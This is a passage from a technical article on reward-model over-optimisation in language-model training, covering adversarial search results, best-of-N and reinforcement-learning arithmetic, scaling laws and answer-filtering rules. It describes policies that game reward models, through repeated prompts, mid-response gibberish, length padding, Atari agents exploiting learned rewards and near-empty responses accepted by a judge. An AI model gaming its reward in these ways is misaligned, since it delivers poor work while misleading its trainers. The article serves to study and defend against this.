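A high score is a fault only if the response is poor. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore looked for low-quality responses that reward models score above ordinary ones. The Nvidia-led study covered three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. An attempt succeeded if the reward model preferred the new response to the ordinary one and the judge preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, the researchers applied the same test to a policy they had trained on an ordinary reward for three times the optimal duration.

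| Reward model | Search, human judges | Search, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Search, Llama 405B as judge | Over-trained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Bukharin and colleagues summarise the success rate as over 80%. The human results are above 80% for two of the models and just below it for the largest. Each human figure is based on about 50 responses and has a standard error of up to about 6 percentage points. Llama 405B agreed with the human judges far less often on the 70-billion-parameter model. Responses that fool a reward model can also fool a language-model judge, and here both come from the Llama 3 family, so they may share some errors.

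The three reward models had different weaknesses. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model could give a high score to a long response with gibberish in the middle. The largest model overrated text without punctuation.

Bad responses that scored high with one Nemotron model did not score high with the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. A fixed collection of bad responses found with one reward model may therefore be of little use for testing another, even when both come from the same company.

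### When disagreement is informative

If two reward models give a response very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether such disagreement indicates a low-quality response. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same preferences in different orders and used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the gold standard.

On the out-of-distribution responses from the search, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70, so disagreement could account for about half of the variation in gold reward (0.70² = 0.49). On ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, and disagreement accounted for almost none of the variation. The ordinary responses had lower disagreement, so small differences between them may have been mostly noise.

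This supports using strong disagreement to flag a response for checking. It is weaker support for subtracting disagreement from every reward during training, since most responses early in training are ordinary. Disagreement also can't reveal a fault that both reward models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search would miss a bad response that all the reward models overrated.

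### Retraining on the failures

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data. In each pair, the chosen response was an ordinary one and the rejected response came from the search. They trained a new reward model from scratch, searched it for new faults, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

They trained policies on the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward models and used other models to judge the results. On real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a gold reward model, the highest quality reached during training rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality fell less afterwards.

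The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A developer relying on that benchmark would have seen little reason to choose the retrained model, although it could withstand much longer training.

Two rounds of retraining tripled the total computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Using many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the bad responses were too similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them. No person checks the labels, so if the search picks up a good but unusual response, retraining teaches the reward model to score it low. The experiments don't show whether the method would repair the 340-billion-parameter model, since the retrained models were much smaller.

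### How often would a policy give these responses?

A 100% success rate in a search doesn't mean that a policy will ever give such a response in normal use. In the test with a gold reward model, the search succeeded on all 128 held-out prompts, while the over-trained policy succeeded on 7.6% of them. A stricter criterion also required the response's gold reward to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below that of ordinary responses. The search still succeeded on every prompt, but the policy's rate fell to 1.3%. Many of the policy's responses were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

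Christian and colleagues leave the same question open for single tokens. A reward model scores whatever text it receives, and it is unclear how its odd preferences interact with the policy's tendencies and the KL penalty. They also listed the most probable first tokens for the same prompt, and the asterisks that begin bold text ranked second for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. A high reward for bold text could therefore affect a real policy, because the policy is already likely to produce it.

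In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues met a related problem when they compared two language models by the logarithm of the ratio of their token probabilities. The largest values often belonged to "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce. They solved this by multiplying each value by the token's average probability in the two models. For example, a token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ has a log-ratio of 6.9, and one whose probability rises from 10% to 40% has a log-ratio of 1.4. After weighting, the values are about 0.000000003 and 0.35.

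An evaluator can also record each high-scoring response's probability under the starting policy, but shouldn't dismiss a response just because that probability is tiny. Suppose a response has a starting probability of 10⁻⁹, and all others have the same lower reward. With β = 0.05, a reward lead of about 1.04 points is enough for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective to produce that response half the time, because the factor exp(r/β) is then about 10⁹ times larger for it than for the others.

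Training may never reach that policy, because it uses responses sampled from the current policy. A million samples from the starting policy would have only a 0.1% chance of including this response. If similar but more common responses also had high rewards, reinforcing them during training could make the rare one more likely. An evaluator can check for this by scoring versions between an ordinary response and the rare one, and seeing whether the reward rises toward the rare one.

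## What happens when a model is selected or trained on these rewards?

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favour the responses with the highest rewards, so a fault too rare to affect a reward model's accuracy can still determine much of what users receive.

### How selection magnifies a rare fault

Suppose a policy produces some faulty type of output with frequency e, and the reward model always scores that type above everything else. One sample avoids the fault with probability 1 − e, and all N samples avoid it with probability (1 − e)^N. Best-of-N therefore returns the faulty type with probability

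1 − (1 − e)^N

A response type that turns up once in 1,000 samples appears in 40% of batches of 512. Because it has the top score, best-of-N picks it whenever it appears. With batches of 693, best-of-N picks it half the time.

In an invented example, ordinary responses have gold rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. One response in 1,000 is faulty and has a gold reward of −3, but the reward model gives it the highest proxy reward.

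| Samples (N) | Chance of returning the fault | Mean gold reward without the fault | Mean gold reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 512 | 40% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 3.8 | −3.0 |

The gold reward peaks at about 70 samples and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. This proxy reward model would still have a pairwise accuracy of 99.8% on random pairs of the policy's outputs.

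### Training makes the fault more common

Best-of-N always samples from the same policy, so e stays fixed. Reinforcement learning updates the policy after each batch to make responses with above-average rewards more probable, then samples the next batch from the updated policy. If each update doubles the odds of the faulty type, that type grows from 0.1% of outputs to about 50% after ten updates and 99.9% after twenty.

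A KL penalty limits this growth, but a small lead in reward can overcome it. With β = 0.05, if a type of response that initially appears once in 1,000 samples scores 0.35 higher than all others, the best KL-penalised policy produces it just over half the time. Training is also likely to find such a type quickly, since 40% of batches of 512 responses contain it from the start.

Sampling alone could hardly match training with a KL penalty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that imitating the KL-penalised policy with samples from the starting policy can take about exp(R/β) samples, where R is the range of the rewards and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 485 million samples.

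Language-model judges have the same weakness: in one case, a policy trained on a judge's verdicts collapsed into near-empty responses that the judge accepted.

### The Atari experiments

An early demonstration used video games, where the game's own score provides a ready-made gold reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. Their reward model was a neural network that received the screen image with the score blacked out. It learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long, using the Bradley-Terry model. In most runs, a program made up to 6,800 of these comparisons using the true game score.

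Normally, the agent and the reward model trained together. The annotator compared clips of the agent's recent play, and the reward model learned from the new labels. Ibarz and colleagues tested the finished reward models from successful runs by freezing them and training new agents on them from scratch.

Using a finished reward model gave no significant improvement in any game, even though it should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents did much worse. The training curves for these games, one run each, show the learned reward rising while the game score falls sharply, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

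Ibarz and colleagues found persistent failures of this kind only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued during training, the game score sometimes dropped while the learned reward rose, especially if the labels were noisy, but the drop was temporary. Once an agent exploited a loophole often enough, the annotator saw clips of that behaviour and could correct the reward model by labelling them.

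*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) connects the problem to distributional shift, because an agent needs accurate rewards even in situations it has never encountered. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution, but they suggested detecting out-of-distribution inputs and deferring to a person, or widening the training data.

They also warn that loopholes are hard to distinguish from creative solutions. Their example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A filter that rejected everything unfamiliar would also reject such moves.

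A language model writes the text that the reward model scores, so it can produce odd inputs more directly than an Atari agent, which can exploit only the screen images it can reach by playing.

### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as a language model is optimised further. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In the training pairs, the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO.

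They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward R, relative to its starting value, followed two simple formulas:

best-of-N: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The fitted coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and the method. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper decline. For best-of-N, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

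With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. About a third of that gain is lost at 60,000 samples, and all of it at about 24 million, so best-of-N with a reward model like this is unlikely to end up worse than the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. That test is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

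With larger proxy reward models, the coefficients changed smoothly and the decline became weaker. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data clearly raised the gold reward, while training on the same data four times instead of once did not change it.

A larger policy did not over-optimise more. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

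Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so a KL limit that suits best-of-N can't be reused for PPO without adjustment. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

The KL penalty did not measurably improve gold reward at a given KL divergence. It only made gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping training early. A KL penalty can still improve the final policy, as some reports have found, because stopping early helps when training would otherwise continue past gold reward's peak. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

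They also estimate the benefit of updating the reward model during training, as Ibarz and colleagues did in Atari. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with fresh labels at each stage, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gold reward of

b × d × log k

This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the stages' distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and it can hold only up to some number of stages.

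### Why does the gold reward fall?

Random error in the proxy explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. On average, the share of a gain in proxy reward that is real is

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

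With equal variances, the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls, so noise of this kind can't explain the decline in the experiments.

Gao and colleagues expect out-of-distribution failures to be the main cause. As optimisation moves the policy's responses away from the reward model's training data, the proxy and gold rewards become less closely related. This interpretation is plausible, but their curves alone don't establish it, because KL divergence measures distance from the starting policy rather than from the reward model's training data.

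### When more samples stop helping

Huang and colleagues analyse best-of-N for a single prompt and an imperfect reward model. They bound its regret, the gold reward it loses, relative to a good policy. Once N is large enough, and leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most

R × C × log(R/ε) / N + ε × √N

Here R is the range of the rewards and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the starting policy. The coverage coefficient C is large if the starting policy rarely gives the responses that the good policy favours.

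As N grows, the first term falls because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response, and the second rises because the batch is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. With R = 1, C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at about 150 samples, where it is 0.18. At 10,000 samples it is 1.0, which is the range of the rewards, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The second term comes from the same arithmetic as the selection example. Suppose a response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the reward model overrates it by 1. The error adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error, but the response appears in 63% of batches of 1,000 responses. Huang and colleagues use such rare, overrated responses to prove that the regret really can grow with N. They add that it may be impossible to know in advance where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

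Even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3) in the worst case, whereas the best possible method achieves ε. For an error of 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, again leaving out constants. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible result under a stricter condition, which limits how much more probable *any* response can be under the good policy than under the starting policy.

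To avoid the decline, Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism. Instead of always returning the response with the highest reward, it aims to multiply each response's starting probability by

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where β sets the caution and λ makes the resulting probabilities sum to one. The weight rises linearly with the reward and can't exceed about R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, a once-in-1,000 fault could therefore make up at most about 2% of the output, however many samples the developer draws. Best-of-512 would return it 40% of the time.

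Huang and colleagues tested both methods with four reward models. The table shows how much the methods changed the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset, relative to ordinary sampling. The uncertainties are about one percentage point.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
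| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-8,192 did worse than ordinary sampling only with OASST, the smallest reward model. With the two best reward models, it did about as well as the more cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but kept N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that best-of-N did well partly because answers to these tasks are scored only as right or wrong, which makes the stricter coverage condition easier to meet.

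### How preference data limit the gain

Aouad and colleagues studied how far the amount of preference data limits optimisation. In their theory, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M responses. It contains no information about any other response, so the expected reward of each of those is the average. A policy can therefore do better than average only by choosing well among the compared responses.

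The best of n such draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. A KL divergence of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues combine the two limits:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Ten times as much preference data raises the useful KL divergence by about 2.3, which for best-of-N corresponds to about ten times as many samples. The gain itself grows slowly. If pM increases from 1,000 to 10,000, the limit rises only from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations.

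To test this, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest mean gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.0%. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted slightly better. A proxy that was still improving at 8,192 samples would also have a higher peak than the one recorded.

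The same pattern appeared when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 responses to approximate the best KL-penalised policy. They did not train a policy, so the experiment does not show whether the formula holds for PPO, which can reach responses that the starting policy almost never gives.

The theory also shows that gains can stall without any extreme scores. They would stall even with an ideal reward model that gave every uncompared response an average score. Gold reward falls only if there is a further cause, such as overrated responses.

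### Does distance from the training data explain it?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that policies that stayed closer to the reward model's training data over-optimised more. If unfamiliar responses were the whole explanation, these policies should have over-optimised less. The researchers first trained the 14-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-14B on general chat preferences, using DPO with three values of β. A higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each policy on GSM8K prompts, with the mean score of three small reward models as the reward.

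| β in DPO | Disagreement between reward models | Over-optimisation measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

As β rose, the distance of the responses from the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163. But the reward models disagreed more, and the measure of over-optimisation increased. If these results are reliable, a response can be close to the training data and still receive an untrustworthy reward.

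The distance measure is too crude to rely on heavily. Sahoo and colleagues averaged the hidden states of a small sample of chat responses, then measured the cosine distance from that average to the hidden state of each new response. For a training set of 50,000 examples, their rule would give a sample of about 224. The average can also lie far from every real example. Suppose half of the training examples point 60 degrees to one side of the average and half point 60 degrees to the other. Each has a cosine distance of 0.5, while a response that points in the same direction as the average has a distance of zero, although it resembles none of them. The difference in prompts is another problem, because the reference sample is general chat and the new responses are solutions to mathematics problems.

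The over-optimisation measure also has problems. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up only the positive differences. If the starting accuracy in a batch is zero, the formula divides by about 10⁻⁷, which may explain why the difference reached about −3 million in one run. The difference was negative for most of the training, so the totals in the table leave that part out.

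Sahoo and colleagues claim statistical significance at the 5% level, but three values would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. They report no repeated runs. They also used β to set the strength of the penalty in the second stage of training, so the three policies differed in more than their initial training.

Their explanation also conflicts with their measurements. In the introduction and conclusion, they attribute the result to responses that lie *further* from the training data. They also say that a higher β makes the policy's responses less varied, but the measured variety was almost the same for all three policies. The experiment is a reason to measure distance and disagreement separately, but it is weak evidence that cautious training causes over-optimisation.

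### Over-optimisation on familiar responses

A better-supported objection to blaming only out-of-distribution responses is that reward models also make errors on familiar ones. On the planet question, a reward model may score the wrong letter A above the correct B. If the policy answers A 10% of the time, a batch of 16 responses has an 81% chance of containing at least one A. A common error on familiar responses therefore takes far fewer samples to do damage than a rare error.

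Length is the best-known example for longer responses. If a reward model favours long answers, a policy can raise its reward by padding a 200-word answer to 350 words, even if the training data contain many answers of both lengths. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Correcting for length doesn't necessarily prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

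A reward model can also learn to favour the wrong behaviour from human labels. When people rather than a program compared the Atari clips, they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The reward model had learned what the annotators preferred, but their preferences were a poor guide to the game score. A filter that removes only unfamiliar responses would not catch errors like these.

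## How does filtering work when the valid answers can be listed?

When a prompt allows only a few answers, a program can reject any output outside that set before the reward model's score affects selection or training. The filter doesn't fix the reward model, which would still give the invalid output E a score of 9.0 on the planet question.

### The algorithm

1. Extract the final answer from the output, for example the letter after "Answer:".
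2. Normalise it by removing spaces, punctuation and brackets and ignoring case, so that "(b)." becomes "B".
3. Look it up in the prompt's own answer set. H is valid for a question with ten options but not for one with four.
4. If the answer is in the set, use the reward model's score. If it isn't, or if the program finds no answer, reject the output.

This membership filter doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so it accepts the wrong letter A as well as the correct B. A program that does check correctness is called a verifier. Verifiers extract and normalise answers in the same way as the filter, so most of the evidence about those two steps comes from research on verifiers.

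A developer who knows the correct letter for every prompt could reward it directly, without a learned score. The membership filter is useful when the options are known but the answer isn't, or when the reward model also judges the explanation. A learned score can help even when the answers are known. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PPO on Chinese school mathematics. Accuracy on the Ape210K test set was 84.1% with a learned reward and 82.1% with a reward for matching the known answer.

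Extracting the answer is the easiest step to get wrong. A script that takes the first standalone capital letter would read "A good guess is B" as A. A script that takes the last one would accept 300 words of gibberish followed by "B", and Bukharin and colleagues found that a reward model could give high scores to responses with gibberish in the middle. Requiring the whole output to be a single letter prevents this, but only works for prompts that don't ask for an explanation.

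Some sets of valid answers must be defined by a rule instead of a list. In *APPA* (2026), a policy has to order several options, and the program measures the share of required letters it can recover as valid and non-duplicate. This share makes up 15% of the reward, and an output that the program can't parse at all gets zero.

### Discard, resample or give a floor reward

After rejecting an output, the developer can discard it, sample a replacement, or keep it with a low fixed reward, called a floor.

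For best-of-N, the choice between discarding invalid outputs, giving them a floor score, and resampling matters only if the filter rejects the whole batch. If 80% of a policy's outputs for a prompt are invalid, that happens in 2.8% of batches of 16. Discarding then leaves nothing to return. With a floor score, an invalid output is returned, while resampling continues until a valid one appears.

In training, only the floor teaches the policy to avoid invalid outputs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage:

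advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable. A discarded output gets no advantage value. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per possible answer, the update to the discarded output's number is exactly zero, because the advantages of the remaining outputs sum to zero. Resampling has the same effect and keeps the group at full size, but it requires about 4% more samples if 4% of outputs are invalid and five times as many if 80% are.

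The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test of discarding against a floor. The rejected outputs were responses cut off at a length limit before they reached an answer, and the reward was a check of the answer rather than a learned score. The average reward is then

share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish

When unfinished responses score zero, the average is 0.30 if 60% of responses finish and half of those are correct. If only 40% finish but 70% of those are correct, the average drops slightly, to 0.28. Discarding unfinished responses instead would make the same change raise the average from 0.50 to 0.70.

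The training runs matched this calculation. When the developers discarded truncated responses, accuracy among finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses also rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. When they gave truncated responses zero reward instead, that share fell and overall accuracy rose. They later tested both policies with a length limit four times as long and found the same accuracy, so discarding had no lasting benefit.

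Discarding can also remove most of the training data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run where a large share of responses regularly hit the length limit. Discarding them left too few responses in each group for their rewards to differ, so the policy stopped learning, and the cause wasn't visible in the loss. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

Masking only some truncated responses may work better than masking all or none of them. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) masked a truncated response, by setting its advantage to zero, unless its answer was incorrect or it repeated itself. Masking all truncated responses produced fast early gains and then a decline, while the selective rule was more stable and ended with better performance than either alternative.

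### Where to set the floor

RLHF has long used reward floors. Lambert warns that frequently truncated answers push a reward model's scores out of distribution, and recommends scoring only finished answers and penalising the rest. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a constant reward of −1 for responses without an end-of-text token, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a large negative value such as −10.

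A fixed floor can be too high because the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary. If the valid answers to a prompt score −3 and −5, a floor of −1 gives an invalid output the highest reward in the group. It is safer to set the floor at or slightly below the lowest score among valid answers to the same prompt.

*Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions* (2024) replaces a malformed output's reward R with −|R|, because a fixed penalty had made training unstable. A score of 10 becomes −10, but a score of −2 stays the same, and 0.1 becomes −0.1, which could still be the highest reward in the group.

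### A group of five rewards

Suppose a policy gives five answers to one prompt. Two are correct and score 1, two are wrong but in-set and score 0, and one is out-of-set and scores 10. The mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 3.83, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 2.4)/3.83 = −0.37.

| Treatment of the out-of-set output | Correct answers | Wrong in-set answers | Out-of-set output |
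|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its score of 10 | −0.37 | −0.63 | +1.99 |
| Discard it | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| Floor of 0 | +1.22 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Floor of −1 | +1.07 | −0.27 | −1.60 |
| Floor of −10 | +0.62 | +0.38 | −1.99 |
| Clip its score to 2 | +0.27 | −1.07 | +1.60 |

Without a filter, training makes the correct answers less probable and the invalid output much more probable. Discarding the invalid output gives the remaining answers' advantages the right signs again. Giving it the floor reward of 0 does too, and also makes the invalid output less probable. Resampling gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.82 if the replacement is correct and +1.22 if it is wrong.

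A very low floor distorts training, as any extremely low score does. With a floor of −10, even the wrong answers get a positive advantage. The −10 in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* doesn't necessarily have this effect, because its method estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of comparing the responses in a group.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as one reward in a group of G responses grows without limit, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) and every other advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1). For five responses, these limits are +2 and −0.5. If the out-of-set output scored 100 instead of 10, the correct answers would have an advantage of −0.49 and the wrong ones −0.51, so training could hardly distinguish them.

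### Why clipping is not enough

In the example, clipping the invalid output's score to 2 still leaves it with the largest advantage. Clipping it to 1 would give it the same advantage as the correct answers, +0.82, so training would reinforce all three equally.

Clipping can still be useful against other faults. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes capping the reward for individual reasoning steps so that a policy can't keep raising its reward by repeating itself.

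Some methods clip advantages after standardising them, which is too late to restore the contrast between right and wrong answers. *StructReward* (2026) uses groups of eight and clips advantages to between −3 and 3. By Li and colleagues' formula, no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or about 2.65, so this clip never takes effect. It could do so only in groups of at least 11.

Li and colleagues propose measuring each reward from a centre that outliers barely affect, then compressing large differences:

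compressed difference = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

Here u is the reward minus the centre, and κ is the limit that the result's magnitude can approach. With the median as a simple substitute for the method's centre and κ = 2, the correct answers in the five-reward example get 0, the wrong ones get −0.86, and the out-of-set output gets +1.88. The method restores much of the contrast between correct and wrong answers, but it still reinforces the out-of-set output most, because compression keeps the order of the scores.

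Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both quality and variety with a Bradley-Terry reward model. According to the paper, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when the rewards are close together. In the example, subtracting only the mean keeps the full gap of 1 between correct and wrong answers (−1.4 and −2.4), but the out-of-set output gets +7.6. This method is therefore safer when used after a membership filter than in place of one.

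### When the filter misses some outputs

In the invented example of 1,000 outputs, 40 were out-of-set, and there was an 80% chance that at least one of them scored above 3. If a filter catches 36 of the 40, four remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%.

This assumes that the filter's misses are unrelated to the scores. But an output that looks almost like a valid answer might both get past the filter and receive a high score from the reward model. In the worst case, the four outputs the filter misses are always the four with the highest scores, and the chance stays at 80%.

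Even with unrelated misses, nearly nine in ten accepted outputs scoring above 3 would still be invalid, since the expected number of such outputs is 0.16 among the four missed ones and 0.02 among the 600 correct ones. Training also draws many batches. After ten batches of 1,000, the chance of at least one missed output scoring above 3 is back to 80%, even before training makes such outputs more common. A developer should therefore keep reading the highest-scoring accepted outputs during training.

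### Correct answers in an unexpected form

A filter can also reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based verifiers for mathematics marked 14% of correct responses as incorrect on average, mostly when the responses differed in form from the reference answer. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the response or the reference answer as the main cause of such errors.

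*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based verifier with a language-model judge on 500 answers. The rule-based verifier rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In one case, it rejected 0.028672 because the listed answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. The language-model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

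Verifiers often reject correct answers over trivial details. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known answers in ways that preserve their meaning and gave them to four verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one widely used verifier in its default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, often through a final full stop or line break. These rates don't predict how many of a real policy's correct answers a verifier would reject, since a policy doesn't produce the rewritten forms equally often. But they show that a developer should test a filter on harmless variants of every valid answer, which is quick when there are only four valid answers.

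The harm from a false rejection depends on how rejected outputs are treated. Suppose one of the correct answers in the group of five is "B." and the filter rejects it because of the full stop. If rejected outputs are discarded, "B." has no effect on training. If they are given a floor of 0 instead, "B." has an advantage of −0.5, so training makes a correct answer less probable. A developer who is unsure of the filter should discard rejected outputs until they have checked a sample by hand and found that nearly all of them are invalid.

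*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which are unrelated to the form of the response, from systematic ones. For a verifier that gives rewards of 0 and 1, random errors only weaken the training signal, multiplying it by

1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

If no wrong answers are accepted and 14% of correct ones are rejected, the signal keeps 86% of its strength. Format errors are systematic, so this formula doesn't cover them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) simulates such errors by giving zero reward to every answer that uses a common piece of LaTeX notation. A policy can adapt to a rule like this by writing its answers another way, but this is much harder if it almost never produces the accepted form. In an extreme test, the paper gives zero reward to everything in English, which leaves almost no signal at the start of training.

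An answer such as "Jupiter" is correct but is not the letter the prompt asked for. Normalising it to B rewards knowledge, while rejecting it rewards following instructions. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty of less than 1 from the reward of any response in the wrong format, so a correct one still gets a small positive reward. If "Jupiter" replaced the out-of-set output and the penalty were 0.5, it would score 0.5, which is the group's mean, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it.

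### The labour of writing rules

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, object that format rules take too much work and cover too few questions. Someone has to standardise the reference answers, design patterns to extract the policy's answers, and get the policy to write in a form the patterns recognise. They found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 45.4% of questions across many subjects.

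They instead trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to judge whether a response matches a reference answer written by an expert. Policies trained on its judgements did better than policies trained on a rule, and the gap widened with more training data:

| Training examples | Mathematics: rule | Mathematics: model | Many subjects: rule | Many subjects: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
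| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

This is good evidence against using a crude rule for long answers. The rule checked whether the response contained the reference answer, and the mathematics references averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level. A correct response would rarely repeat a reference that long word for word.

It applies much less to short lists. Su and colleagues made the open questions across many subjects by removing the wrong options from a multiple-choice dataset. With the options left in, a lookup would have identified every valid answer. Identifying valid answers therefore takes little work for multiple-choice questions, and more as the number of ways to express an answer grows. Replacing the rule with a trained judge also reintroduces a learned component that a policy can exploit, as *From Accuracy to Robustness*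 found with trained verifiers.

### What a filtered evaluation hides

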